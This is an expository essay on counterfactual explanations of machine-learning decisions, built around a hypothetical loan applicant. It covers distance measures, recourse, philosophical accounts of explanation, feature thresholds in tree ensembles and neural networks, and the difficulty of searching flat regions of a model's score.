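# Counterfactual explanations of models with thresholds and feature interactions: what they miss and what can be used instead

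## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a person, or any other input, for a model to have reached a different decision. An example is "with an income of $35,000 you would have got the loan". Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. The people affected rarely see the model, and seeing it might not help them much, since a large neural network consists of millions of learned numbers. A counterfactual explanation links a change in the input to a change in the output without describing the model's internals.

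The man who might hear that sentence is Mr Jones, a loan applicant whom White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, invented for the purpose. He earns $32,000 a year, has no MBA and owes $8,000, and the bank's model refuses him. (The debt is an addition to the original story, where Mr Jones is a 45-year-old graduate and the MBA comes up only as a course he might enrol on.)

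The features are income, MBA and debt, and Mr Jones's values for them are the input. From the input the model computes a score, such as the probability that he will repay. The bank then compares the score with a decision cutoff. If Mr Jones scores 0.4 and the cutoff is 0.5, the bank refuses the loan. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) warns against confusing the score with the decision. A lender sets the cutoff for its own business reasons, and may well accept an applicant with a fairly high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. If the bank lowered its cutoff to 0.4, Mr Jones would get his loan even though neither he nor his score had changed.

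### The form of the statement and the search behind it

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea the form that most later work starts from. In its template, the model returned score *p* because variables *V* had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If *V* had instead had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, "and all other variables had remained constant", the score would have been *p*′. In the paper's example, an applicant is refused a loan on £30,000 a year but would have got it on £45,000. For Mr Jones, *V* is income alone, and his score rises from 0.40 to 0.5 as his income rises from $32,000 to $35,000. The other variables stay constant, so the Mr Jones who gets the loan still owes $8,000 and still has no MBA.

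An altered input that receives the other decision is a counterfactual instance. There are usually a great many of them. Mr Jones on $35,000 is one, but so is Mr Jones on $350,000 with no debts, and hardly anyone would find the second useful. So Wachter and colleagues look for the instance closest to the original, an idea they take from philosophers' talk of the "closest possible world", and they find it by solving

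$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i,x')$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the original input, Mr Jones's actual data, and *x*′ is the altered input being tested. The model is *f*, and *w* is the set of weights it learned in training. The search changes the input while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights while keeping the data fixed. The target output *y*′ is a score of 0.5. The squared term measures how far the model's output for the altered input is from the target, *d* measures how far the altered input is from the original, and λ sets how much the first distance counts relative to the second.

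Suppose the distance from Mr Jones to his better-paid self is 0.5 (the units are explained below). Leaving him as he is adds no distance but misses the target by 0.1, which is 0.01 when squared. With λ at 1, the total to be minimised is 0.01 if he stays and 0.5 if he moves, so the search would leave him refused. Between these two points, moving gives the lower total only once λ passes 50. That is why Wachter and colleagues solve for *x*′, raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs) Methods & Discussion*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, lists the need to tune λ this way, with no principled rule for setting it, as a weakness.

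The squared term penalizes overshooting the target as well as falling short of it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a valid counterfactual only has to get past the cutoff, and that aiming for a score of 1 forces needlessly large changes. They replace the squared term with a penalty that falls to zero once the score reaches about 0.73, so their method can return an instance some way beyond the cutoff.

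### Closest by which distance?

Everything now hangs on *d*. Income runs in the tens of thousands, an MBA is a yes or a no, and there is no natural exchange rate between the two. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation (take how far each person in the data lies from the median, then take the median of those gaps) and adding up the results:

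$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A change in a feature then counts for less if that feature varies a lot from person to person. For a categorical feature such as the MBA, Mothilal and colleagues count a change as 1 and no change as 0.

Suppose the deviation is $6,000 for income and $4,000 for debt, and a search finds four altered versions of Mr Jones that the model would approve. The table gives their distances from the real Mr Jones under five rules. The middle three rules use the scaled changes.

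| Altered Mr Jones | Features changed | Sum of scaled changes | Straight-line distance | Largest single change | Sum of unscaled changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income $35,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3,000 |
| Income $34,000 and an MBA | 2 | 1.33 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2,001 |
| Debt $5,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3,000 |
| Income $33,500 and debt $6,500 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 3,000 |

The same model gives Mr Jones different explanations depending on how distance is measured. Under the rule of Wachter and colleagues, he is told that he needed $35,000. Under Euclidean distance, he is told that he needed a smaller raise and a smaller debt, because squaring makes several small changes count for less than one big one. If the rule only counts the features changed, the raise and the repayment tie. If the features aren't rescaled, the MBA is the closest option, because two years of business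 school then count as much as one dollar.

The same thing happens with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Unscaled squared distance gave an LSAT score of 20.6 and a grade-point average of 8.4, which no student can have. Scaling by standard deviation gave an LSAT score of 34.1 and a grade-point average of 2.9. The median-based sum gave an LSAT score of 34.9 and left the grade-point average unchanged. The median-based sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which is a large part of its appeal because a change to one feature is easier to understand than changes to six.

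Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, observe that the many existing methods define "closest" differently. The nearest counterfactual therefore always seems to depend on someone's choice of distance, and a recipient who sees only the explanation cannot tell which distance was used.

### Few features, or several answers

A change can also be small in the sense that it involves no more features than necessary. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of features that is causal, meaning that setting all of them to agreed replacement values changes the decision, and irreducible, meaning that setting only some of them does not. Martens and Provost used this definition in 2014 for documents, where the set consists of words whose removal changes the document's label. Wachter and colleagues thought that method was too closely tied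 to text to apply easily to other kinds of data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call this a misreading and extend the definition to features of any type.

This minimality is a different thing from nearness. Let the replacement values be an income of $34,000 and an MBA, and suppose that neither is enough alone. Then income and MBA together form an irreducible set. Make the replacement income $35,000 and income suffices by itself, so the pair is no longer irreducible. Make it $90,000 and income is still an irreducible set of one, although the man described is now a long way from Mr Jones. In the other direction, the version of Mr Jones that came out nearest in a straight line changes two features when one would do. (Logicians have stricter notions of a minimal reason, which come up under explanations with logical guarantees.)

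One refusal can have several irreducible explanations. For a single applicant in a real credit dataset, Fernández-Loría and colleagues list three: the loan was larger than average, the income was below average, and the two credit-score features were below average. Replacing the features in any one of these explanations with average values would have reversed the decision. Wachter and colleagues had already argued for giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, partly because a single one may depend on changing something the person cannot change and omit an easier option.

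Running the search several times can produce such a set, but the runs often return near-copies. Mothilal and colleagues search for all the instances at once and add a reward for variety. They build a table with an entry 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of instances, and the reward is the table's determinant, which is zero when two instances coincide. For two instances, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the entry for that pair. In Mr Jones's case, the reward is about 0.09 for two instances with incomes of $35,000 and $35,300, and about 0.80 when one instance has the higher income and the other has the lower debt. On four datasets, their method returned up to ten distinct, valid counterfactuals almost every time, but these lay further from the original input than those from methods that optimise for closeness alone.

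There is no settled number of counterfactuals to show. The Munich slides describe a method by Dandl and colleagues that produced 69 valid counterfactuals for one credit applicant, which is surely more than anyone would want to read.

### Understanding the decision and changing it

Wachter and colleagues say the recipient of an explanation might want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. White and d'Avila Garcez reduce these three aims to two, understanding and recourse, where recourse means being able to get the better decision by changing one's own features. Contesting a decision depends mostly on understanding it. For example, an applicant who learns that his income decided the outcome can check whether the bank recorded it correctly. The two aims correspond to two questions in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020):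 which profile would have got the loan, and which actions would have led to that profile?

The answers can be very different. The doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a student who gets five of ten multiple-choice questions right and fails. "Had you ticked A on question 3 and B on question 6, you would have passed" is a good counterfactual, but it is useless for the resit, for which the student needs to learn derivatives and integrals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a patient who learns that the system would not have warned him of a heart attack had he been a woman. This explains the warning, but he cannot act on it. A designer still cannot drop such features from every explanation, because a counterfactual that is not allowed to change ethnicity can hide a racial bias in the model.

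Distance also suits one of the two aims better than the other, because it doesn't measure effort. The thesis compares two people who each need another $700 a month, one earning $8,000 and the other $1,200. The distance is the same for both, though the effort clearly differs. Distance is also the same in both directions, but Karimi and colleagues note that spending $500 is easier than saving it. These problems may not matter much to someone who only wants to know how the model behaves.

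Criticisms of counterfactual explanations come in two kinds. Some critics argue that the advice is bad. Others, such as White and d'Avila Garcez, object that counterfactual instances explain little. This second criticism is about understanding, and it would apply even if all the advice were sound.

Counterfactual explanations are also limited as a guide to recourse because they describe the model, not causes in the world. To check the claim about $35,000, the bank changes the income entered in the system, leaves the other inputs alone, and reads the new score. Wachter and colleagues say that they use no causal knowledge and treat the variables as independent. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that the explanation is still causal in a limited sense, because the input causes the output and anyone with access to the system can test this. The test doesn't show whether Mr Jones would be more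 likely to repay if he earned more.

Acting on the explanation can change inputs that it held fixed. Suppose the applicant chooses the option that requires an income of $34,000 and an MBA, and borrows to pay the fees. He then has the income and the degree, but his debt is well above the $8,000 that the explanation assumed, so the model may refuse him again even though the explanation was true when he received it. To advise him properly, the bank would need a causal model of how degrees, debts and incomes affect one another. Karimi and colleagues think that anyone offering recourse should mainly aim to give recommendations based on such a model. They also report that most methods instead compute the nearest counterfactual instance, because this doesn't require a causal model.

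## How much one counterfactual tells about a model

White and d'Avila Garcez take their standard from the philosophy of science. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation has to answer questions about how the outcome would have differed if its causes had differed. An older view holds that explaining an event means deducing it from a general law and the facts of the case. A stock counterexample to the older view is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. Every man who does so avoids pregnancy, so we can validly deduce from true premises that he will too, but the pills have nothing to do with it. On Woodward's account, this deduction explains nothing because the man would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

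Under his definition, an explanation of why a variable *Y* has the value *y* consists of a generalisation that relates changes in some variable *X* to changes in *Y*, and a statement of *X*'s actual value. Both must be at least roughly true, and together they must yield *y*. The generalisation must also correctly give some different value that *Y* would take if someone intervened to change *X*. An intervention is a change to *X* that can affect *Y* only through *X*. Interventions are often hard to carry out in the world, but with a model they only require entering a different input, such as a different income.

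Suppose Mr Jones's score follows this formula for incomes between $20,000 and $50,000, with income in thousands of dollars:

$$\text{score} = 0.40 + \frac{\text{income} - 32}{30}$$

An income of 32 gives 0.40, his actual score. An income of 35 gives 0.50, the decision cutoff, and the formula also works for 33 or 41. The formula and his income together meet Woodward's definition.

White and d'Avila Garcez start from two premises: an explanation of a model's decision has to meet this definition, and a counterfactual instance contains no generalisation. Together with the original input, the instance gives two inputs and two outputs, with nothing to connect them. They conclude that counterfactual instances explain little by themselves and need the support of "a causal equation (or system of equations)".

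They list what a single counterfactual instance leaves out: how much each cause matters relative to the others, the functional form (whether the score climbs steadily, curves or jumps as a feature changes), and any interactions between causes. It may also omit some of the main causes. They illustrate this with two versions of Mr Jones's case. In one, his salary had no effect on the model's output until it reached exactly $35,000. In the other, he needed only $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA. He would be given the same $35,000 counterfactual in both cases. They add that no physicist would accept counterfactual instances in place of the governing equations.

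White and d'Avila Garcez also object that Wachter and colleagues turn a condition on knowledge into a form of explanation without arguing that the first justifies the second. The condition, associated with Robert Nozick, is that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to say that *q* explains someone's belief in *p* if the person would not believe *p* if *q* were false. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The objection seems right as a reading of Wachter and colleagues' paper, though a definition can be useful whatever its origins.

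### Four models, one letter

To make the loan examples exact, we can measure distance as the change in income plus the change in debt, both in thousands of dollars, plus 5 for gaining an MBA. Mr Jones still earns $32,000, owes $8,000 and has no MBA. Four banks use different models, but each model gives him a score of 0.40 and approves at 0.50.

- Model A uses the formula above. The score rises steadily with income and reaches the cutoff at $35,000. Debt and the MBA make no difference.
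- Model B gives 0.40 to everyone below $35,000 and 0.50 to everyone else. Debt and the MBA make no difference here either.
- Model C approves anyone on $35,000 or more, and also anyone on $34,000 or more who has an MBA.
- Model D approves people on $35,000 or more only if they owe at most $10,000.

Models C and D, like B, give 0.50 to the people they approve and 0.40 to the rest.

Under all four models, the nearest counterfactual is Mr Jones with an income of $35,000, at distance 3. Model C has another counterfactual, in which he earns an extra $2,000 and has an MBA, but it is at distance 7. Model D has a condition on debt, but he already meets it, so it adds nothing to the distance. All four banks can therefore send him an identical letter, including the two scores.

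The models differ at other inputs:

| Altered Mr Jones | Distance | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income $35,000 | 3 | Approved, 0.50 | Approved, 0.50 | Approved, 0.50 | Approved, 0.50 |
| Income $33,500 | 1.5 | Refused, 0.45 | Refused, 0.40 | Refused, 0.40 | Refused, 0.40 |
| Income $34,000 and an MBA | 7 | Refused, 0.47 | Refused, 0.40 | Approved, 0.50 | Refused, 0.40 |
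| Income $35,000 and debt $12,000 | 7 | Approved, 0.50 | Approved, 0.50 | Approved, 0.50 | Refused, 0.40 |

Models A and B always give the same decision and differ only in their scores. Model C treats the MBA differently from A and B, and Model D treats debt differently.

Three more facts, one for each of the lower rows and none of them an equation, would distinguish the four models, but only for someone who already knows that the model is one of them. Mr Jones doesn't know that, so he can't tell which three questions to ask.

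### What the letter does settle

By itself, the sentence about $35,000 gives the model's decision at two points. The model refuses Mr Jones as he is, and it approves him if his income is $35,000 and everything else stays the same.

The letter's statement that the applicant would be approved at $35,000 does not even determine the decision at $36,000. A model that approved people at $35,000 and refused them at $36,000 would be strange, but the letter would still be true of it. Most people would take the letter to mean "at least $35,000", and some writers phrase their examples that way. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a sample explanation in which the applicant would get the loan if his income were "greater than $15,000". A single instance cannot support that claim, because it covers every income above $15,000.

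If the bank adds that this was the *nearest* counterfactual, and if its search was exact, Mr Jones learns more. An exact search is one that cannot miss a closer instance. In that case the model approves no input at a distance below 3. Gaining an MBA costs 5, so all the inputs this covers are ones where he has no MBA. They are the ones that satisfy

$$|\text{income} - 32| + |\text{debt} - 8| < 3$$

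On a chart of income against debt, this region is a diamond with Mr Jones in the middle. The model refuses him everywhere inside it. For example, it would refuse him with an income of $34,999 and his current debt, with his current income and a debt of $5,001, or with an income of $34,000 and a debt of $7,500. The guarantee covers only the inside of the diamond, so for all he knows, paying his debt down to exactly $5,000, which puts him on the edge, would have worked as well as the raise.

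The diamond covers about 0.2% of the space of all incomes up to $100,000 and all debts up to $50,000, with and without an MBA. Nobody in it has an MBA, so Model C's second route to approval doesn't show. Nobody in it earns $35,000 either, so Model D's debt limit doesn't show. Because the assurance covers only decisions, the score inside the diamond can rise as in Model A, stay flat as in Model B, or dip and recover, as long as it stays below the cutoff.

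Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They wanted explanations that help people judge whether a model's output would go up if one feature went up and the others stayed the same. In an appendix, they argue that even the best counterfactual may give no information about this. If changes to other features are enough to get the desired output, the counterfactual may leave that feature unchanged. If it changes that feature together with another, it can mislead. For instance, an applicant's score might fall when income and debt rise together, although a higher income alone would have raised it. Chen and colleagues left counterfactual methods out of their experiments for this reason, so they have no figure for how often these problems occur.

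### When the search might have missed something

The assurance about the diamond holds only if the search is exact, and the usual methods are not. Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a standard routine for training neural networks, which moves the altered input step by step in whatever direction reduces the total of the two penalties. It can settle at a point where every small step increases the total, even though a point further away has a lower one. To reduce this risk, Wachter and colleagues start the search several times from random points and keep the best result.

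The closest counterfactual found gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. If a search returns a counterfactual at distance 3, the nearest one is at distance 3 or less. Showing that it is exactly 3 requires ruling out any closer counterfactual.

Suppose a fifth model works like Model B, except that it also approves people without an MBA who earn between $33,000 and $33,200 and owe between $7,000 and $7,200. The corner of this pocket lies at distance 1.8 from Mr Jones, so the pocket contains the true nearest counterfactual. The score is flat around the pocket, so the search can find it only by starting inside. If the starting points are spread evenly over the same range of incomes and debts as before, all without an MBA, one in 125,000 will land there. A search with a thousand starts will miss the pocket more than 99% of the time. The bank will then report $35,000 in good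 faith. Its statement about that income will be true, but it will be wrong to claim that nothing closer would have worked.

Models learned from data can have such pockets, even though no loan officer would design one. In a familiar example, a barely visible change to a picture can make an image classifier assign it to a completely different class. Wachter and colleagues describe these "adversarial perturbations" as counterfactuals by a different name. It is harder to say how common such pockets are in a credit model with a few dozen features.

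For Mr Jones, the bank could check every combination of income and debt in the diamond. In whole dollars there are about 18 million, which a computer can run through a small model fairly quickly. One more feature measured in dollars would raise the number to about 36 billion, and real credit models have many more features. This is why most methods rely on a heuristic search, and why "the smallest change" usually means the smallest change the search found.

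### Three ways of being incomplete

*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) examines what a true counterfactual leaves out. Its first example is a woman who earns €50,000 and asks why a bank refused her a loan. She is told that she would have got it if she had earned €100,000.

Her explanation is incomplete as a deduction because it relies on facts about her that it doesn't mention. Asher and colleagues show how much this matters by adding to the condition. If she earned €100,000, she would get the loan. If she earned €100,000 but had a conviction for serious financial fraud, she would not. If the conviction were then overturned and she received a medal, she would get the loan. All three statements can be true together, because "if I earned €100,000" refers to a situation in which everything else stays as close as possible to how it is now. Model D is a milder example.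 The letter about $35,000 relies on Mr Jones's debt being no more than $10,000, but doesn't mention it. This debt limit is an enabling condition, which he already meets and must keep meeting for the raise to work.

The explanation is also globally incomplete, since it doesn't list all the conditions under which the model approves people. A retiree and someone at the start of a promising career could both earn €50,000 and need quite different explanations.

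Finally, a counterfactual can be locally incomplete, when several quite different counterfactuals are true of the decision about one person. Asher and colleagues call a decision like this overdetermined. Under Model C, the decision about Mr Jones is overdetermined because a raise to $35,000 would reverse it, and so would a raise to $34,000 together with an MBA. That is fairly harmless, but suppose the bank would have lent to the woman on her actual salary if she had been a man. The statement about €100,000 would still be true, and a bank that wanted to hide its bias could give her only that statement.

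The experiment on law students is an example of this. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network that picked up a racial bias from its data, and they report explanations for five students, using the median-based distance. To get an average prediction, both of the black students would have needed to be white and to have a different entrance exam score. For the three white students, the explanation mentions only the exam score, so a white student could not tell from his own explanation that race affected the network's predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

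These gaps are common among existing methods. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish necessary from sufficient counterfactual reasons, and explanations of one input from explanations of the whole model. They find that nearly all existing methods produce only sufficient reasons for one input.

Asher and colleagues use more counterfactuals to supply what a single one leaves out. If every feature has finitely many values, the set of all counterfactuals true of a person gives a complete explanation, without any equations, of how the model could have reached the other decision for that person. But even for a simple loan model, this set may be too large for anyone to take in.

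How little one counterfactual tells depends on the model. Asher and colleagues count how often the decision flips as the condition becomes more specific. Under Model A, once Mr Jones's income is high enough, adding facts about his debt or education doesn't change the decision, but under Model D, a debt of $12,000 flips it back. When the decision flips rarely and there are few alternative ways to change it, the complete explanation for one person comes close to a general rule for the model, and a handful of counterfactuals can serve the purpose for which White and d'Avila Garcez want an equation. They regard a model that needs a huge set of counterfactuals as a poor theory of what it is meant to predict.

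### Does an explanation need an equation?

Wachter and colleagues call counterfactual explanations "intentionally restricted", because they give just enough information to alter a decision and don't try to convey the logic involved. They think even the 941 weights of their small law school network would be hard to convey. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes counterfactuals as showing what would have to change to get a certain prediction rather than why the model made the present one.

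This reply is only partly convincing. Wachter and colleagues put helping people understand a decision first among their aims. They decline to explain the model's internals, but Models A to D differ in which outputs they give for which inputs. White and d'Avila Garcez also treat the model as a black box, so they are not asking for an account of its internals either.

White and d'Avila Garcez grant that their equations may include logistic functions, interaction terms and exponents, and they suggest that a bank customer might be content with a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactual instances instead. This leaves out a lot. Income is the only feature that matters in Models A and B, so the chart for each would have a single bar and would not show the customer a threshold at $35,000, which was their own example.

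People without training may be able to use more than a bar chart, at least in simple cases. Chen and colleagues asked online workers whether a model's output would rise if one of its two features rose. The models had learned saddle-shaped functions, so the right answer depended on where the input lay. Each group had twenty people, who each answered fifteen practice questions with feedback and then fifteen test questions. Those who saw no explanation got 49% of the test questions right, the same as guessing. Those who saw the output of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear equation around the input, got 69% right (give or take about 12 percentage points), though some of them never learned to use it. Two other kinds of importance score did not help. So some laypeople can use the slope of a local equation to answer a what-if question about a model with two features. No group saw counterfactuals,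 so we don't know whether people would have done worse with them.

Asher and colleagues think the amount of detail should depend on what puzzles the person asking. If Mr Jones thought that $32,000 was plenty, the $35,000 counterfactual corrects his mistake. If Model C made the decision and he is puzzled because a friend earning $34,000 got a loan, he needs to hear about the friend's MBA. They add that the explanation must reveal any prejudicial factor, even if he doesn't ask about it. Because the bank has to find out what he believes, which it can't do with a form letter, Asher and colleagues model the exchange as a game in which the applicant questions the bank.

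A more basic worry is that Woodward's standard is too strict for explaining one decision about one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* discusses an example by Michael Scriven, in which someone says that an inkwell tipped over because his knee hit the desk. This seems to explain the spill perfectly well, though it includes no law. Carl Hempel, who held that explanations need laws, answered that the remark tacitly implies one, namely that whenever a knee hits a desk with an inkwell on it and certain further conditions hold, the inkwell tips over. On another reading of his answer, the remark is only a sketch of a fuller explanation. But people who understand the remark usually don't know the law or the further conditions, so it's hard to see how these could be what gives them understanding.

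Mr Jones is in a similar position. He learns from the letter that his income kept him from getting the loan, and that is a reason even if he has never heard of a function. But unlike in the inkwell case, there is certainly a function behind the letter. The bank has it and can query it as often as it likes, so it can hardly claim that the fuller explanation is out of reach.

Woodward also asks for less than Hempel did. He doesn't require a law, and the generalisation has to be right about only one changed value of *X*. Read strictly, his definition might admit the two-line list "$32,000, refused; $35,000, approved", because the list relates a change in income to a change in the decision, is true, and holds under one intervention. White and d'Avila Garcez get a stricter result because they read "generalisation" as an equation that contains a complete set of direct causes.

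The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats explanation as a matter of degree. The wider the range of interventions over which a generalisation holds, the more what-if questions it answers and the better it explains. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring correctly only until someone stretches the spring too far, but it still explains something. On this view, the letter to Mr Jones is an explanation with about the narrowest range possible. White and d'Avila Garcez come close to agreeing when they call counterfactual instances "at best, shallow causal explanations". The models above support their claim that one counterfactual explains little, but it doesn't follow that only an equation can explain more. Their standard may also suit other targets better. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020)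 also draws on Woodward, but applies his ideas to a model's general behaviour and deliberately sets aside the explanation of particular events.

Even without an equation, an explanation can list the variables that must not change. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, builds on Woodward and argues that a successful explanation must name the variables that people have to leave alone for it to hold. In his example, a bank lends to anyone whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. Someone with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, and gets the loan. Suppose the bank tells a prospective applicant with these figures that his income and deposit are enough. He concludes that he doesn't need such high savings and spends 20,000. His total drops to 150,000 and the bank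 turns him down. Beckers remarks that he would be quite right to be upset. If the explanation had listed savings among the variables to leave alone, he would have known not to spend them.

For Mr Jones under Model D, the letter would then read, "With an income of $35,000 you would have got the loan, provided that your debt stayed as it is." From this he would know not to borrow $4,000 after his raise, but not that he could borrow $2,000 and still get the loan. Under Model A, debt makes no difference, so the same proviso would be a needless warning.

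## Models that ignore a feature until a cutoff

In one of White and d'Avila Garcez's versions of the loan story, Mr Jones's salary has no effect on the model's output until it reaches exactly $35,000. This is unusual only if "output" means the score, in which case the description fits Model B but not Model A, whose score climbs steadily. If "output" means the decision, the description fits both models, because a yes-or-no decision has to switch somewhere.

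The useful definition is therefore about the score. Take one person, hold all their features fixed except one, and let *g*(*v*) be their score when that feature has the value *v*. A flat region is a range of values over which *g* stays the same. A feature threshold is a value *t* at which *g* jumps after being flat:

$$g(v)=c\ \text{ for } t-w\le v<t,\qquad g(t)=c+h$$

Here *w* is the width of the flat region just below the threshold and must be positive, and *h* is the size of the jump, which can be positive or negative but not zero. For Mr Jones's income under Model B, *t* is $35,000, *c* is 0.40 and *h* is 0.10. The feature threshold is an income, unlike the decision cutoff of 0.50, which is a score.

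Crossing a feature threshold does not always change the decision. Suppose a model's output were 0.40 for incomes below $33,000, 0.45 for incomes from $33,000 to $35,000, and 0.50 for incomes above $35,000. The model would have two income thresholds, but Mr Jones would get his loan only by crossing the one at $35,000.

Models A and B approve exactly the same people, but the difference between them matters once the bank moves its cutoff. If the bank lowers the cutoff to 0.45, Model A approves Mr Jones at $33,500, but Model B still refuses him below $35,000. If the bank raises it to 0.51, he needs $35,300 under Model A, and Model B refuses him at any income. The difference also matters if the bank uses the score to set his interest rate.

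### Where thresholds come from

Decision trees are the most common source of this behavior. A tree sends each applicant down a series of branches, and at each branch it compares one feature with a fixed number, the split value. All applicants who reach the same leaf get the same score. Model B is a tree with a single split, at an income of $35,000.

Most lenders that use trees would use hundreds of them and add up or average their scores, as random forests and boosted trees do. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) notes that these ensembles are still among the strongest predictors for data in tables. It also notes that an ensemble cannot distinguish two values of a feature if no split value lies between them, because every tree sends both the same way. So an ensemble's score is also made of flat regions and jumps. But 100 trees with five levels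 of splits can have 3,100 splits, and if several hundred of these concern income, the flat regions may be only a few dollars wide. The result is a staircase that could look a lot like Model A. The width of the flat regions and the height of the steps would matter more to Mr Jones than whether there are any.

Thresholds can also come from written policy. A lender might refuse everyone who earns less than some minimum, whatever the model's score. Such a threshold is easy to disclose because it is already written down.

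Neural networks can come very close to having thresholds. Many are built from units that output zero until their input passes a certain point and then rise in a straight line. With income in thousands of dollars, two such units are enough for this score:

$$\text{score}=0.40+\max(0,\ \text{income}-34.9)-\max(0,\ \text{income}-35)$$

Below $34,900 both units output zero, and the score is 0.40. Between $34,900 and $35,000 the score climbs by 0.10. Above $35,000 the increases from the two units cancel out, so the score stays at 0.50. Strictly speaking, this network has flat regions but no threshold, because its score never jumps, though an applicant would hardly notice the difference. Older types of unit have much the same effect because they follow an S-shaped curve that becomes almost flat at both ends, which engineers call saturation.

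### What a partial raise earns

Suppose that Mr Jones gets a raise to $34,000 and not the full $35,000. Under Model A his score is now 0.47, two thirds of the way to the cutoff. Under Model B it is still 0.40, and the raise has earned him nothing. The letter about $35,000 gives him no means of telling which has happened. ("Even if" explanations, which have their own section below, state the refusals at such in-between incomes.)

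The letter also doesn't cover what happens above $35,000, where the score could plausibly fall. A tree learned from data might have another split at $60,000, above which the score drops because a few well-paid people in the training data defaulted. Or the score might rise again at $50,000, which would get him a cheaper loan.

Some people follow only part of the advice they get. In *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhou (2023) gives the example of an applicant whose explanation recommends earning another $1,000 a month and who bets that $800 will be enough. Another applicant might have the money to pay off only two of four credit cards. Both then apply again, and if the bank refuses them again, they get a new explanation. Zhou asks whether people who do this end up making more changes in total than people who follow the original explanation exactly.

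If the bank always finds the exact nearest counterfactual, the target it gives an applicant doesn't change when he gets partway there. Zhou proves this for distances that add up the changes feature by feature. Mr Jones starts at distance 3 from the nearest counterfactual, and half the raise takes him to distance 1.5. Every other counterfactual was at least 3 away, so a move of 1.5 can't bring any of them closer than 1.5. Unless there is a tie, his next letter will again give $35,000, and the part of the raise he already has will count in full.

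If the second letter includes his score, he can also detect the flat region after a partial change fails, which he couldn't have done from the original letter. At $33,500 he scores 0.45 under Model A and 0.40 under Model B.

An inexact search can send an applicant back and forth without ever reaching approval. In one of Zhou's examples, a model approves people who have $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, and also people who have $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. An applicant has $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt. A gradient search from there happens to lead to the $40,000 profile, so she goes halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000. From this point, the search happens to lead to the $10,000 profile. Going halfway again returns her to where she started, and if nothing else changes, she will repeat the cycle forever.

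Zhou also ran simulations on two public datasets, one for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and the other for predicting whether borrowers repay. The models were random forests, and the counterfactuals came from DiCE, a software package based on the diversity method of Mothilal and colleagues. Each simulated person made a fixed share of every recommended numerical change, switched each recommended category with the same probability, and asked again, for up to 30 rounds. Zhou measured the effort of a numerical change as the share of the population that the person overtook, and counted each switch of category as 1.

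When people made at least 30% of the recommended change each time, most eventually got the better decision. On the income data, with two of the three search methods, people who took medium-sized steps and picked more or less at random among 20 suggestions needed up to 80% more effort than with full compliance. On the credit data, with the same two methods, small steps took less effort than full compliance. DiCE's suggestions often lie well past the point where the decision changes, so people who move slowly can stop early. In most set-ups, women, non-white people and single people needed disproportionately more rounds as the steps got smaller.

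The simulated people fall short in a very regular way, so the 80% is not a forecast for real borrowers. But real borrowers who do less than an explanation recommends also seem likely to benefit when it overshoots the threshold, and to be worse off when the search gives a different answer each time.

### Searching where the gradient is zero

Flat regions also make counterfactuals harder to find. At each step, the search of Wachter and colleagues uses the gradient, the rate at which its total (λ times the squared gap in the score, plus the distance) changes as each feature changes. For Mr Jones's income in thousands of dollars, at or just above his present $32,000, the rate is

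$$2\lambda\,(\text{score}-0.5)\times\text{slope of the score}+1$$

where the 1 is the cost of moving another $1,000 away. Under Model A, the slope is 1/30 and the gap at the start is 0.1, so the rate is 1 − λ/150. Once λ passes 150, the rate is negative and the search moves up. At λ = 1,500 it settles at $34,700, with a score of 0.49, and it gets closer to $35,000 as λ grows. Under Model B, the slope is zero and the rate is always 1. Raising income looks like pure cost, whatever λ is, and the search never leaves $32,000.

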